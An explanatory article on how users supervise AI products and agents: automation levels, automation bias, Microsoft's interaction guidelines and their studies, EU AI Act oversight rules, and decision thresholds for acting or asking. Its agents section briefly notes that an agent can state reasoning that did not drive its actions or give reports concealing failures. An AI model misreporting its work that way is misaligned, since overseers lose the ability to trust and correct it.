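# Designing user supervision and feedback in AI products

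## What does it mean to supervise an AI product?

Supervising an AI product means watching, approving, stopping or correcting what it does while remaining responsible for the result. Users need to do this when a product acts for them as well as answering them. Some of these products steer cars, and others are agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. Users also give feedback when they correct the product, rate it or ignore a suggestion, and that feedback may change how the product behaves later. Designers draw on research that began decades before today's language models, with operators of chemical plants, aircraft and remotely controlled vehicles.

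An assistant that manages someone's email reads incoming messages, sorts them, drafts replies and, with permission, sends them. The account owner saves time, but is also the only person who can notice that a reply promises a discount nobody agreed to. A car that keeps its lane and holds its speed on the motorway puts its driver in a similar position. Long trips are less tiring, but the driver must watch the road throughout and is responsible for a crash.

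In a power station, trained staff are paid to watch the machinery, and other people use the electricity. In a consumer AI product, one person has both roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) bases its argument on this double role. The user of an agent pursues their own goal while also granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing what its steps might lead to. The paper traces "human in the loop" to several traditions that have now merged. In aviation, the human prevents accidental harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises grave actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses help to train the system. Someone whose agent handles their email has all of these jobs, usually without preparation for any of them.

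### Before, during and after an action

Before an action, the supervisor gives instructions and sets limits. The owner tells the assistant never to write to clients, or reads its plan before it starts. The driver decides which roads to use lane keeping on. During the action, the supervisor watches and can stop it, redirect it or take over. Afterwards, the supervisor reviews the result and repairs any damage, for example by reading the sent folder, restoring a deleted message or apologising to a client.

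When supervision is most useful depends on the task. A draft does no harm until it is sent, so a check just before sending catches most of what matters. Steering a car has no similar pause for review. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, notes that someone parking an ordinary car reassesses and corrects every 100 to 500 milliseconds. Nobody could approve each correction at that rate, and a collision can't be undone, so nearly all supervision of a lane-keeping car happens while it drives.

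Mitchell and colleagues explain why it isn't enough to supervise an agent only before and after it runs. Nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible system might take, and reviewing the finished output misses some of the errors made along the way. For example, an assistant may produce a good reply after deleting the wrong folder.

A user can intervene in an action without ending it. In one of Herrmann's examples, a car is parking itself when a group of preschoolers approaches, and the driver pauses it until they have passed. In another, the driver sees that the car will roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. She can take the wheel and park the car herself, or tell the system to change direction farther from the tree for this maneuver only. Of these three interventions, pausing takes the least mental effort and adjusting the system takes the most, because the driver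 has to know what the system responds to.

### What a supervisor has to do

A supervisor must notice that something needs attention, understand it, decide what to do, and act in time. Suppose the assistant is about to forward a discussion of salaries to a client whose name resembles a colleague's. The owner has to see the recipient line, realise that the address belongs to an outsider, decide to stop the email, and cancel it before it leaves. If any step fails, the email is sent. An owner who managed each step nine times in ten, independently of the others, would stop only about 66 per cent of such emails (0.9 to the fourth power).

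The arithmetic also explains why a single improvement to an interface often disappoints. A louder alert helps users notice a problem but doesn't improve the other steps, such as understanding it. *Automation*, a chapter of Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta's (2025) textbook on human–computer interaction, uses the Boeing 737 MAX disaster as a warning. The pilots could feel that something was wrong but did not understand what, because they did not know about the aircraft's anti-stall system. When faulty sensor readings triggered the system, they ended up working against it.

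Time is the tightest constraint in the car. At 110 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to look up and understand the scene travels some 90 metres before touching the wheel. The email owner has more time, unless the assistant works through forty messages in a minute. Regulators tend to assume that people can meet these demands. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene and override, but Mitchell and colleagues object that such governance frameworks barely address whether anyone can realistically do so at each decision point.

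### Levels of automation

How much a supervisor has to do depends on how much the machine does first. The best-known scale for this has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control remote underwater vehicles and manipulators at different degrees of automation. The descriptions below follow the version in Hornbæk and colleagues' chapter, and the email examples are illustrations.

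| Level | What the computer does | An email assistant at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The owner reads and writes everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | A menu lists every possible action |
| 3 | Narrows the options | Three short replies appear under the message |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | One draft appears, which the owner may use or ignore |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | The reply goes out when the owner clicks "allow" |
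| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | The reply goes out in 30 seconds unless the owner cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | The reply goes out and a notice follows |
| 8 | Informs the human only if asked | The owner must open a log to learn of the reply |
| 9 | Informs the human only if it decides to | The assistant reports the replies that it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | The owner can neither see nor stop the replies |

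For a distracted user, the biggest step on this scale is from level 5 to level 6, because the system stops waiting for approval and sends the reply unless the user objects. From level 7 up, the user can object to a particular action only after it happens, and from level 8 up, the user may never learn that it happened.

However, a single number describes real products poorly. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens split automation into four kinds that match stages of human thought: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each kind can have a different level. The email assistant might open every message unasked and rank them all by urgency, which puts acquiring and analysing information near the top of the scale. It then proposes one reply (level 4 for deciding) and waits for a click before sending it (level 5 for acting).

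The lane-keeping car has a flatter profile, with every stage of its narrow task at about level 7. Its camera finds the lane markings, its software works out the car's position and picks a correction, and a motor turns the wheel, all without asking the driver, who sees only a symbol on the dashboard. The driver still has to choose the route and spot hazards such as a ladder lying in the road. An assistant that files newsletters and reports it afterwards is also at level 7, so a designer cannot tell from the level alone how much attention the system needs from the user. The 2000 framework therefore calls for judging a proposed level first by its effects on the person (workload, awareness, complacency and loss of skill), then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of its mistakes. Car makers and regulators use a separate set of numbered levels for driving, which divides responsibility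 between car and driver.

Splitting the stages also shows that approving every outgoing reply can give the owner a false sense of full control, because approval at the last stage cannot fix errors made earlier. If the assistant ranks a solicitor's letter as junk, no draft appears for the owner to approve. Hornbæk and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that highlight parts of a display, where operators stop looking at the parts that aren't highlighted.

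### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating more of a system can leave its operator with more to get wrong. She was writing about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator's two remaining duties are to monitor the system and to take over when it fails.

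People are bad at monitoring for rare events. Bainbridge cites laboratory work from 1950 onwards which found that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Alarms help, but someone still has to notice when an alarm breaks. Plants used to make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

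Taking over is no easier, because automation removes the practice it depends on. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. This skill fades without use, so years of monitoring can turn an expert back into something like a novice. Operators must also take over when something unusual has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal. They lack context too. Bainbridge observes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while someone who must step in suddenly has only minimal information. She calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

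Supervision is also difficult when the machine decides better or faster than its supervisor. Managers install the system because human judgement falls short, then ask a human to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an "impossible task". Her remedies include regular periods of manual control, practice on simulators, and systems that fail obviously instead of compensating for a fault until it is beyond control. She also argues that where a person must check the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

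*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies, some of which complicate it. In one, manual control gave better results than an autopilot on a single simple task, but the autopilot did better in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, presumably because it freed them to think. Relieving people of routine work can make them better supervisors if they would otherwise have too much to do.

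The argument also fits the car better than the email assistant. A driver on an empty motorway is close to the laboratory case, watching for something that almost never happens. The email assistant's owner usually faces a stream of drafts and requests, many about matters the assistant has read more thoroughly than the owner has. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who use AI agents also lose skill and awareness, but they describe the evidence as emerging, and research on skill loss among AI users is still at an early stage.

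### Complacency, automation bias and situation awareness

Researchers distinguish two failures of attention, complacency and automation bias. Complacency is a failure to check a system because it seems to be working, as when a driver stops looking at the road because the car has held its lane for an hour. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong, as when a driver can see that old lane markings lead into a construction barrier but still lets the car follow them. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

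In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. These findings cast doubt on the most common safeguard in consumer AI, a line of small print telling users to check the output. They also suggest that people who hand over their email to an AI are at risk of complacency, since they do it to free themselves for other tasks.

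Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Noticing and understanding depend on it. Automation can erode it even in a conscientious user, because people tend to be less aware of changes another agent makes than of changes they make themselves. For example, an owner who only approved last week's replies may be less likely to remember what they promised than one who wrote them.

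### What feedback changes

When an owner rewrites an assistant's draft email, the edit may change only that email, the assistant's future behaviour towards that owner, or the model behind everyone's assistant. These effects differ in how long they last and whom they reach, and which ones occur depends on how the company has built the product.

Correcting the result at hand affects only that case. The owner replaces "Dear Dr Okafor" with "Hi Chidi" and sends the message, or the driver steers around a pothole and the car resumes driving. Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes like these, and wants the return to normal operation to be automatic and obvious, so that nobody forgets to switch back or wrongly believes they have.

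Changes to settings or memory last longer and affect one user. For example, the owner tells the assistant to use first names with this client from now on, or the driver selects a longer following distance. Herrmann argues that a user who routinely has to make the same correction should be able to reconfigure the system, and he describes a cautious way to do so. A plant operator who doubts a warning that a pump is about to fail can keep a spare ready and let the pump run. She can then try a higher alarm threshold and check against old cases whether it would still have caught the real failures. Without a similar test, a preference that suited one message can make many later messages worse.

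A company may collect users' edits, ratings and approvals and use them to train the model, which can change the product for everyone. The user who gave the feedback sees no immediate difference and cannot undo its effect on the model the way they could delete a saved preference. If users are not told which of these effects a thumbs-down button has, they have to guess. Some will press it expecting the assistant to remember, and others will withhold a useful complaint because they worry about where it goes.

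At this point, the quality of supervision affects the product as well as the task. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. Clicking "allow" leaves the same record whether or not the owner read the request, so a developer who trains on those records can reward the model for actions that nobody examined.

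## What do the design guidelines ask for, and do products follow them?

Design guidelines are short rules about how a product should behave towards its users. Microsoft, Google, Apple and IBM have published guidelines for AI products, on topics such as how to present an uncertain answer or let a user undo a mistake. Many of these rules describe what a product must provide before users can supervise it or give it useful feedback.

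In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) proposed Microsoft's set of 18 guidelines and described in detail how they chose and tested each one. They grouped the guidelines by when a user is likely to need them. The table gives shortened versions.

| Moment | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Initially | G1: make clear what the system can do. G2: make clear how well it can do it |
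| During interaction | G3: act or interrupt at a suitable time. G4: show information that fits the task. G5: follow social norms. G6: avoid reinforcing social biases |
| When wrong | G7: make the system easy to call on. G8: make it easy to dismiss. G9: make it easy to correct. G10: ask or do less when in doubt. G11: make clear why the system acted as it did |
| Over time | G12: remember recent interactions. G13: learn from the user's behaviour. G14: change cautiously. G15: encourage detailed feedback. G16: convey what the user's actions will change. G17: provide global controls. G18: announce changes |

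### The guidelines on supervision and feedback

Eight of the 18 deal most directly with supervision and feedback: G2, G8, G9, G10, G11, G15, G16 and G17.

G2 is about how often the system makes mistakes. A user who knows that an email assistant misfiles one message in fifty can decide how often to check the junk folder. The examples Amershi and colleagues collected from real products were much vaguer. A music service introduced its recommendations with "we think you'll like", and the person testing it rated this as a clear application of G2. A navigation app broke the guideline by giving arrival times without indicating how accurate they were.

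G8 and G9 cover what users can do about an unwanted result. Under G8, users should be able to dismiss or ignore the system easily, as when someone says "never mind" to a voice assistant. Under G9, they should be able to edit its output or recover from its errors easily. If a navigation app saves the wrong parking spot, the user can drag the marker to the right place. By contrast, one activity tracker let users delete a wrong step count but not change it.

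Under G10, a system that is unsure what the user wants should ask or do less. A phone keyboard follows G10 when it offers three or four words instead of inserting its best guess. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, this is roughly a drop from level 7 (act, then inform) to level 3 (narrow the options). How unsure a system should be before it holds back is a separate problem. Eric Horvitz, later one of Amershi's co-authors, approached it in 1999 by weighing the benefits of acting against the drawbacks.

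Under guideline G11, users should be able to get an explanation of what the system did. One navigation app labelled its route the fastest. Another called its route the "best" without giving any criteria, so a driver who knew a quicker road could not tell whether the app had missed that road or rejected it for some reason.

G15 and G16 concern feedback. Under G15, users should be able to comment on a particular result while they work. Excel, for example, shows the question "Is this helpful?" with each suggested insight. Under G16, users should also learn what their comment or action will change. One music service followed G16 by telling listeners who pressed "like" that they would get more recommendations of that kind. A photo organiser did not follow it, because it gave no sign that it would learn anything when users saved or dismissed an album. A thumbs-down button with no explanation satisfies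 G15 but not G16.

Under G17, products should give users settings that control what the system monitors and how it behaves. These settings affect every later result, whereas G9 is about correcting a single result. Early testers often confused the two guidelines and listed settings as examples of correction, so the researchers added the word "global" to G17.

### How Microsoft's researchers chose the 18

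Amershi and colleagues gathered 168 recommendations from company guidelines, AI products, customer feedback, press articles and research papers. Three of the researchers sorted these into 35 concepts. They then cut the list to 20 by dropping any that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI.

Eleven members of the team tried out the 20 guidelines on 13 products and features, including email filters, a navigation system and a web search service. Each spent an hour looking for places where a product applied or violated one. The team then merged some guidelines, split others that covered several things, and removed those with few or no applications, leaving 18.

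One of the merged guidelines was "informing the user when to take control". The team found few applications of it and decided that it was a case of G10, along with a similar guideline about falling back to a human. But the wording of G10 doesn't mention when the user must take over. This omission matters little in a photo organiser or a shopping site, but in a car that steers itself, when the driver must take over is one of the most important things the interface has to communicate, and the 13 products included no cars.

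The researchers also left out rules they couldn't check by looking at a screen. For example, they dropped the advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning" because it concerns how developers build the model. This omission matters more for an agent than it did for a recommender. Users of an email assistant will notice whether developers let it send anything in its first week, even if no button represents that decision.

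### What the test of 20 products found

The main test involved 49 people who worked in or studied interactive product design. The researchers chose 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories: shopping, navigation, music, activity tracking, autocomplete, social networks, email, voice assistants, photo organisers and web search. Each participant examined one AI feature of a product they already knew. For every guideline, they looked for examples, rated each example on a five-point scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied", and explained the rating. They could also answer that a guideline did not apply.

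After the researchers removed duplicates and misunderstandings, 785 examples remained. Participants found 313 applications and 277 violations of the guidelines, rated 89 examples as neutral, and answered "does not apply" 106 times.

The products did best on G1 (telling users what the product can do), G4 (showing relevant information) and G12 (remembering recent activity). Amershi and colleagues single out G2, G11 and G17 as relevant but often violated. G11, which covers explanation, had one of the highest numbers of violations, although many researchers were already working on explanation. Some participants found no explanation, and others found one that didn't help. One email service listed the factors it used to judge importance, but a participant could not tell whether they all counted equally.

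The three often-violated guidelines are all among the eight on supervision and feedback. The three most widely followed guidelines make a feature more convenient or easier to discover, which also helps sell it. A company has less to gain from telling customers how often its product is wrong. Amershi and colleagues mention that a search engine also has a reason not to explain its ranking, because website owners could use the explanation to manipulate the results.

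The 313 applications and 277 violations don't amount to a compliance rate of 53 per cent, because participants were told to look for both, and a trivial example counted as much as a serious failure. Some guidelines are also hard to judge in a single session. For example, nobody reported an instance of G10 in the two social networks, and one participant pointed out that an outsider can't easily tell when a system is in doubt.

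The study therefore supports only the limited claim that the guidelines are relevant, meaning that designers can recognise where many kinds of product apply or violate them. It did not compare users of compliant and non-compliant products, or count the errors each group caught, so it did not measure whether following the guidelines benefits users. The judges were design practitioners recruited through mailing lists at a large software company, and all the features were recommenders, filters and simple assistants that predated agents.

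In a last round of testing, eleven experts compared the old and new wording of nine guidelines and preferred the new wording for all but G15. Five of them still found it somewhat hard to tell G1, which covers what a system does, from G2, which covers how well it does it. If experts can confuse the two, designers may well believe that a list of features has covered both.

### What users prefer

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), again including Amershi, tested how following the guidelines affects ordinary users' opinions of a product. They ran 18 online experiments, one for each guideline, in which participants read short descriptions of two fictional office products, Kelso and Ione. One followed the guideline and the other violated it. In the experiment on G9, both products suggested slide layouts, but only one let the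 user adjust the layout afterwards.

Li and colleagues also varied how they described the AI's performance. All participants read that the product sometimes made mistakes, but some read that it worked well most of the time and the rest read that it sometimes worked well. Everyone rated both products on measures such as trust, usefulness and feeling in control, then chose one and explained why.

The experiments on G2 and G16 failed. In the other 16, 87 per cent of the 1,043 attentive participants preferred the product that followed the guideline. The table shows the results for the remaining six guidelines on supervision and feedback.

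| Guideline | What only the compliant product offered | Chose that product | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| G8 | A button to dismiss slide suggestions | 56 of 61 | Control: 0.23 |
| G9 | Changes to a suggested layout | 56 of 60 | Control: 0.32 |
| G10 | A list of words, when unsure, instead of automatic completion | 62 of 66 | Control: 0.20 |
| G11 | An explanation of recommended charts | 64 of 65 | Trust: 0.14 |
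| G15 | A way to comment on suggested charts | 60 of 66 | Small effects on nearly all ratings |
| G17 | A setting that always treats chosen contacts as important | 58 of 65 | Control: 0.10 |

The effect is generalised eta squared, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from following or violating the guideline. A value of 0.32 means about 32 per cent. Li and colleagues count values from 0.02 as small, from 0.13 as medium and from 0.26 as large. The rows are not a ranking of the guidelines, because the experiments used different products and features.

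In one of the two failures, G2, the compliant product said "Here are designs you might like" and the other said "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. A design practitioner in the 2019 study had rated a very similar hedge, "we think you'll like", as a clear application of G2, so wording that designers accept as following the guideline may not help users judge how well a product works.

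For G16, one product displayed a message after the user pressed "like" or "dislike", while the other only changed the colour of the button. Li and colleagues had meant the colour change to violate the guideline, but 47 of 62 participants thought that it conveyed the consequences too. The colour change confirms that the product has registered a click but doesn't show which later suggestions will be different, and many participants didn't seem to miss that information. Seventeen participants preferred the colour change because they disliked the message.

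The result for G11 suggests that trust can be a misleading measure of success. Participants trusted the product more when its description said that an explanation was available. They never saw the explanation, so it can't have helped them judge the recommendation. The gain in trust was very slightly larger when the AI worked less well. If real users react the same way, a product could follow G11, score well in a survey and still increase overreliance.

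Other answers point to similar side effects. In the G15 experiment, 21 participants expected a product that asked for feedback to learn from it, although the company may not have built it to do so. In the G17 experiment, one participant preferred the product without the setting for important contacts. They expected it to fail and said they would therefore be "watching it more closely". Although this is a single comment, it fits the research on complacency, since a control that makes users feel safe can give them a reason to stop checking.

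All of these findings are based on participants' opinions of a paragraph of text. The participants did not use the products or experience their mistakes, and Li and colleagues accept that reading a scenario cannot replace using a product day to day. They also suspect that their one-line descriptions failed to convey the frustration of working with a poor AI. The experiments give good evidence that people want to be able to dismiss, correct and control what an AI does, but do not show whether people who have those controls catch more errors.

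### How product teams use the guidelines

Microsoft offers the HAX (human-AI experience) Toolkit to help teams apply its guidelines. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, the Microsoft web page that introduces the guidelines, advises teams to start with the Design Library, which has examples and design patterns for each guideline, and then go through the HAX Workbook together to decide which guidelines to prioritize and how to implement them. The toolkit also includes the Playbook, which generates examples of typical failures in language-based products so that teams can plan for them before building anything.

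The Workbook's emphasis on priorities reflects how the researchers meant teams to use the guidelines. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, the article that announced them, warns against treating them as a simple checklist, because designers will often have to make trade-offs between them. It also suggests that high-stakes uses such as semi-autonomous vehicles may need their own versions of the guidelines.

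Google's equivalent is the People + AI Guidebook, which has chapters on user needs, data collection, mental models, explanation and trust, feedback and control, and errors. For *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (2023), Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, researchers and product managers about how they used the guidebook. The interviewees came from 23 teams in 14 organisations, and 16 worked at Google.

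They used the guidebook for much more than design. Some used it to teach colleagues, and 11 of the 23 teams had written their own guidelines, with the guidebook as a benchmark. Several cited it to win arguments. A product manager said that without shared principles, a discussion about a feature comes down to personal preference, and that tying a recommendation to a guideline makes it more persuasive. A user researcher said that data scientists had questioned whether findings from a few interviews would generalise, and that it helped to show that the findings matched the guidebook.

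The guidebook also changed some products. One participant said their team had added explanations, feedback options and "a lot of control" because of it. A design lead in healthcare used a grid that combined the model's confidence, the risk of errors and the user's familiarity with the system. When the risk was high, the confidence was low and the user was inexperienced, the team provided many more explanations and controls.

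More often, the guidance came late. Most participants discovered problems during testing or after launch, through error reports or because people didn't use the feature. One team released image classification features without good ways for users to give feedback, saw the effect on real users, and was still working on more flexible controls. To show colleagues the difference, its design lead had sketched four versions of a feedback screen, ranging from one with no feedback option to one with a clear explanation. Such work competes with a team's other tasks. When a researcher proposed adding explanations to a product, the team asked how high a priority they were and whether the first release needed them.

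Participants generally believed that the guidebook had improved their products, but several didn't know how to measure the improvement. They talked about adoption, satisfaction, engagement and task completion time. None of these shows what share of errors users catch, and some could improve while supervision gets worse, since a user who approves everything without reading it finishes sooner.

The sample is probably biased in the guidebook's favor. Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people who had already used it, and they acknowledge that such people may be unusually keen on guidelines. Google funded the study, and two of the researchers had helped develop industry guidelines, though those two did not conduct the interviews. The interviews show how willing teams use guidance but provide little evidence of how many teams ignore it.

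A team's choice of guide matters too. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) combined the guidelines of Apple, Google and Microsoft into a single structure and found that the three companies emphasised different areas.

### Generative AI and agents

The Microsoft and Google guidelines date from a time when most AI features classified or ranked things. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and may give different results for the same request. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, argue that this variability raises problems the older guidelines don't cover. For example, if a user dislikes a picture that matches their request, it is unclear whether the system has made an error.

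Weisz and colleagues at IBM developed six design principles through a literature review, feedback from designers, checks against existing products and trials with two product teams. Three are new interpretations of familiar concerns: design responsibly, design for mental models (users' understanding of how the system works), and design for appropriate trust and reliance. The other three are particular to generative AI: design for variability, co-creation and imperfection. They advise, for example, generating several results so the user has a better chance of finding a suitable one.

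They also suggest that G11 may matter less in generative products. Someone who wants an attractive picture can judge it by looking, and may not care how the model produced it. This is reasonable for a picture but not for an agent. If an email assistant has moved forty messages, the owner needs to know why before deciding whether to stop it, reverse the change or let it continue.

Explanations are also harder to get from agents. Mitchell and colleagues note that it can be practically impossible to find out why an agent chose a tool or changed its plan, because the relevant details are long, appear quickly and are scattered across several components. An agent can also state reasoning that did not drive its actions, or give a report that conceals a failure. A designer could display such a misleading account and still meet the wording of G11.

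Companies that sell agents or tools for building them have begun to publish their own guidance. Mitchell and colleagues examined material from Anthropic, Salesforce and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Anthropic emphasises user control, where the user gives input at the start and the agent returns to the user when it needs to. Salesforce and AWS describe the roles a human in the loop can have. Mitchell and colleagues object that this guidance neglects what supervisors need, and that Salesforce and AWS don't address how people behave when they supervise for a long time. If an agent decides when to consult its user, the user also depends on it to recognise its own mistakes.

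### The eight guidelines applied to an email assistant

Two email services were among the 20 products in the 2019 study, both with a feature that separated important messages from the rest. Their record shows how far a simple mail filter was from meeting the eight guidelines:

- On G2, one service's help page made clear that the filter would make mistakes and would improve with use.
- On G10 and G11, the same service did badly. It gave no sign of being unsure about a message, never asked for help, and offered no reason for its choices.
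- On G15, the other service let users mark a message as important when the filter had not.
- On G16, a participant could see that such actions had some effect, but not what it was.
- On G17, the first service had only an on/off switch.

An assistant that misfiles a message causes an inconvenience, but one that also writes and sends replies can do more harm, so it has to do more to meet the same guidelines. The following designs are illustrations.

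| Guideline | What the owner of the assistant would have |
|---|---|
| G2 | A monthly count of drafts sent unchanged, edited and rejected, by type of message |
| G8 | A way to cancel a reply before it leaves |
| G9 | An editable draft, and a way to restore messages that the assistant moved or deleted |
| G10 | A question when two contacts have similar names, instead of a guess |
| G11 | The earlier message or instruction on which a reply relies |
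| G15 | A way to mark one sentence of a draft as wrong |
| G16 | A notice that a correction affects this draft, this client or all future mail |
| G17 | Settings for which folders the assistant may read and whom it may write to |

G8 changes most when a product moves from filtering to acting as an agent. In the 2019 study, a shopping site followed G8 by placing recommendations low on the page, where customers could scroll past them without consequence. But if an assistant sends each reply after 30 seconds unless the owner cancels it, ignoring the reply means sending it. In G8, "dismiss" and "ignore" mean nearly the same thing, but they have opposite results when an agent acts by default.

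G9 is also limited. The owner can restore a deleted message but can't recall an email a client has read, and sending a correction is a poor substitute. For irreversible actions, most of the protection has to come from G8, G10 and G17, which take effect before the assistant acts.

Current products cover parts of this list. Mitchell and colleagues report that chatbot companies tell users the system can make mistakes and advise them to check important information. This is a weak form of G2, because users don't learn how often or where the mistakes occur. Agents also ask for approval while they work, so the user can refuse an action. But an agent that asks about every action isn't following G10, which reserves questions for cases of doubt. Frequent requests can lead to approval fatigue, in which users become less attentive to approval prompts after seeing many of them.

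### Where guidance becomes law

Design guidelines are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act requires some of the same things of high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and credit scoring. An assistant that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that drafts ordinary email would not. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval rules.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

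- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

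Much of this list resembles the guidelines. Understanding the system's limits corresponds to G1 and G2, G11 makes the output easier to interpret, and overriding or reversing the output depends on G8 and G9. None of the 18 guidelines matches the duty concerning automation bias.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

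A more basic objection to rules of this type is that people are mostly unable to do what the rules expect of them. The researcher Ben Green argued this in 2022 after surveying 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms in government. He added that such rules can do harm, because they make a flawed system look safe and let vendors and agencies blame the person overseeing it. His objection applies to the duty to remain aware of automation bias, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions did not prevent that bias.

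One reply is that Article 14 puts the main burden on the provider, which must build a system that people can oversee. A company whose interface hides information that an overseer needs may have breached the Act. However, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply a stop button and clear instructions without showing that anyone presses the button in time. Green's proposal would require evidence of effective oversight from governments. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and present evidence that the planned oversight works.

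Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's doubt but want to make human oversight work. They propose that developers add deliberate pauses at important points and design interfaces that help people regain situation awareness. Employers would train overseers to recognise their own fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades, and make sure they keep practising the underlying skill. These measures suit a bank or a hospital, which can organise shifts and training. Someone supervising an email assistant alone has no one to take over when they get tired, so they depend much more on the product's design.

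## When should the system act, ask or hold back?

Guideline G10 doesn't specify how unsure a system should be before it asks or does less, but *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a way to work this out. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Some researchers at the time wanted to build agents that act for people, while others wanted better tools for people to operate directly. Horvitz argued for combining the two approaches and listed twelve principles for doing so. Under several of these principles, software that may guess wrong should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, ask when a question would settle an important doubt, act at a suitable time, be easy to dismiss, and attempt less when it is less sure.

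Horvitz illustrated the principles with LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. The classifier had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was higher, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit if it was higher still. When it couldn't identify a day and time, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. The paper explains the reasoning behind this design but doesn't measure whether LookOut's decisions helped its users.

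### The threshold for acting

Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes: the system acts or does nothing, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. A simpler version needs only two values. Let B be the benefit of taking an action the user wants and H the harm of taking one they don't want, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected value of acting is

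pB − (1 − p)H

Doing nothing is worth zero, so acting is better when this value is positive, which means when

p > H / (H + B)

If opening the calendar at the wrong time does half as much harm as opening it at the right time does good, LookOut should open it whenever p is above one third. If sending an unwanted email does a hundred times as much harm as sending a wanted one does good, the threshold is 100/101, or just over 0.99.

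The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. A larger screen lowers it, because the window covers less of the user's work. Time pressure also lowers it, because a rushed user loses more when the system fails to help.

### Asking as a third option

Suppose that answering a question takes time and attention worth c to the user, and that the user always answers correctly. If the system asks, it then takes every wanted action and no unwanted ones, so asking is worth pB − c. Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above c/B, and acting without asking is better than asking when p is above 1 − c/H. The system should therefore hold back when p is below the first threshold, ask when it is between the two, and act when it is above the second.

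The table applies these formulas to an email assistant, with illustrative values of B = 10 and c = 1.

| Action | Harm if unwanted (H) | Hold back | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | p below 0.09 | Never | p above 0.09 |
| Archive a message | 20 | p below 0.10 | p from 0.10 to 0.95 | p above 0.95 |
| Reply to a client | 1,000 | p below 0.10 | p from 0.10 to 0.999 | p above 0.999 |

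For the calendar, asking is never the best option, because the question is as bad for the user as the mistake it would prevent. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

### When the reviewer misses errors
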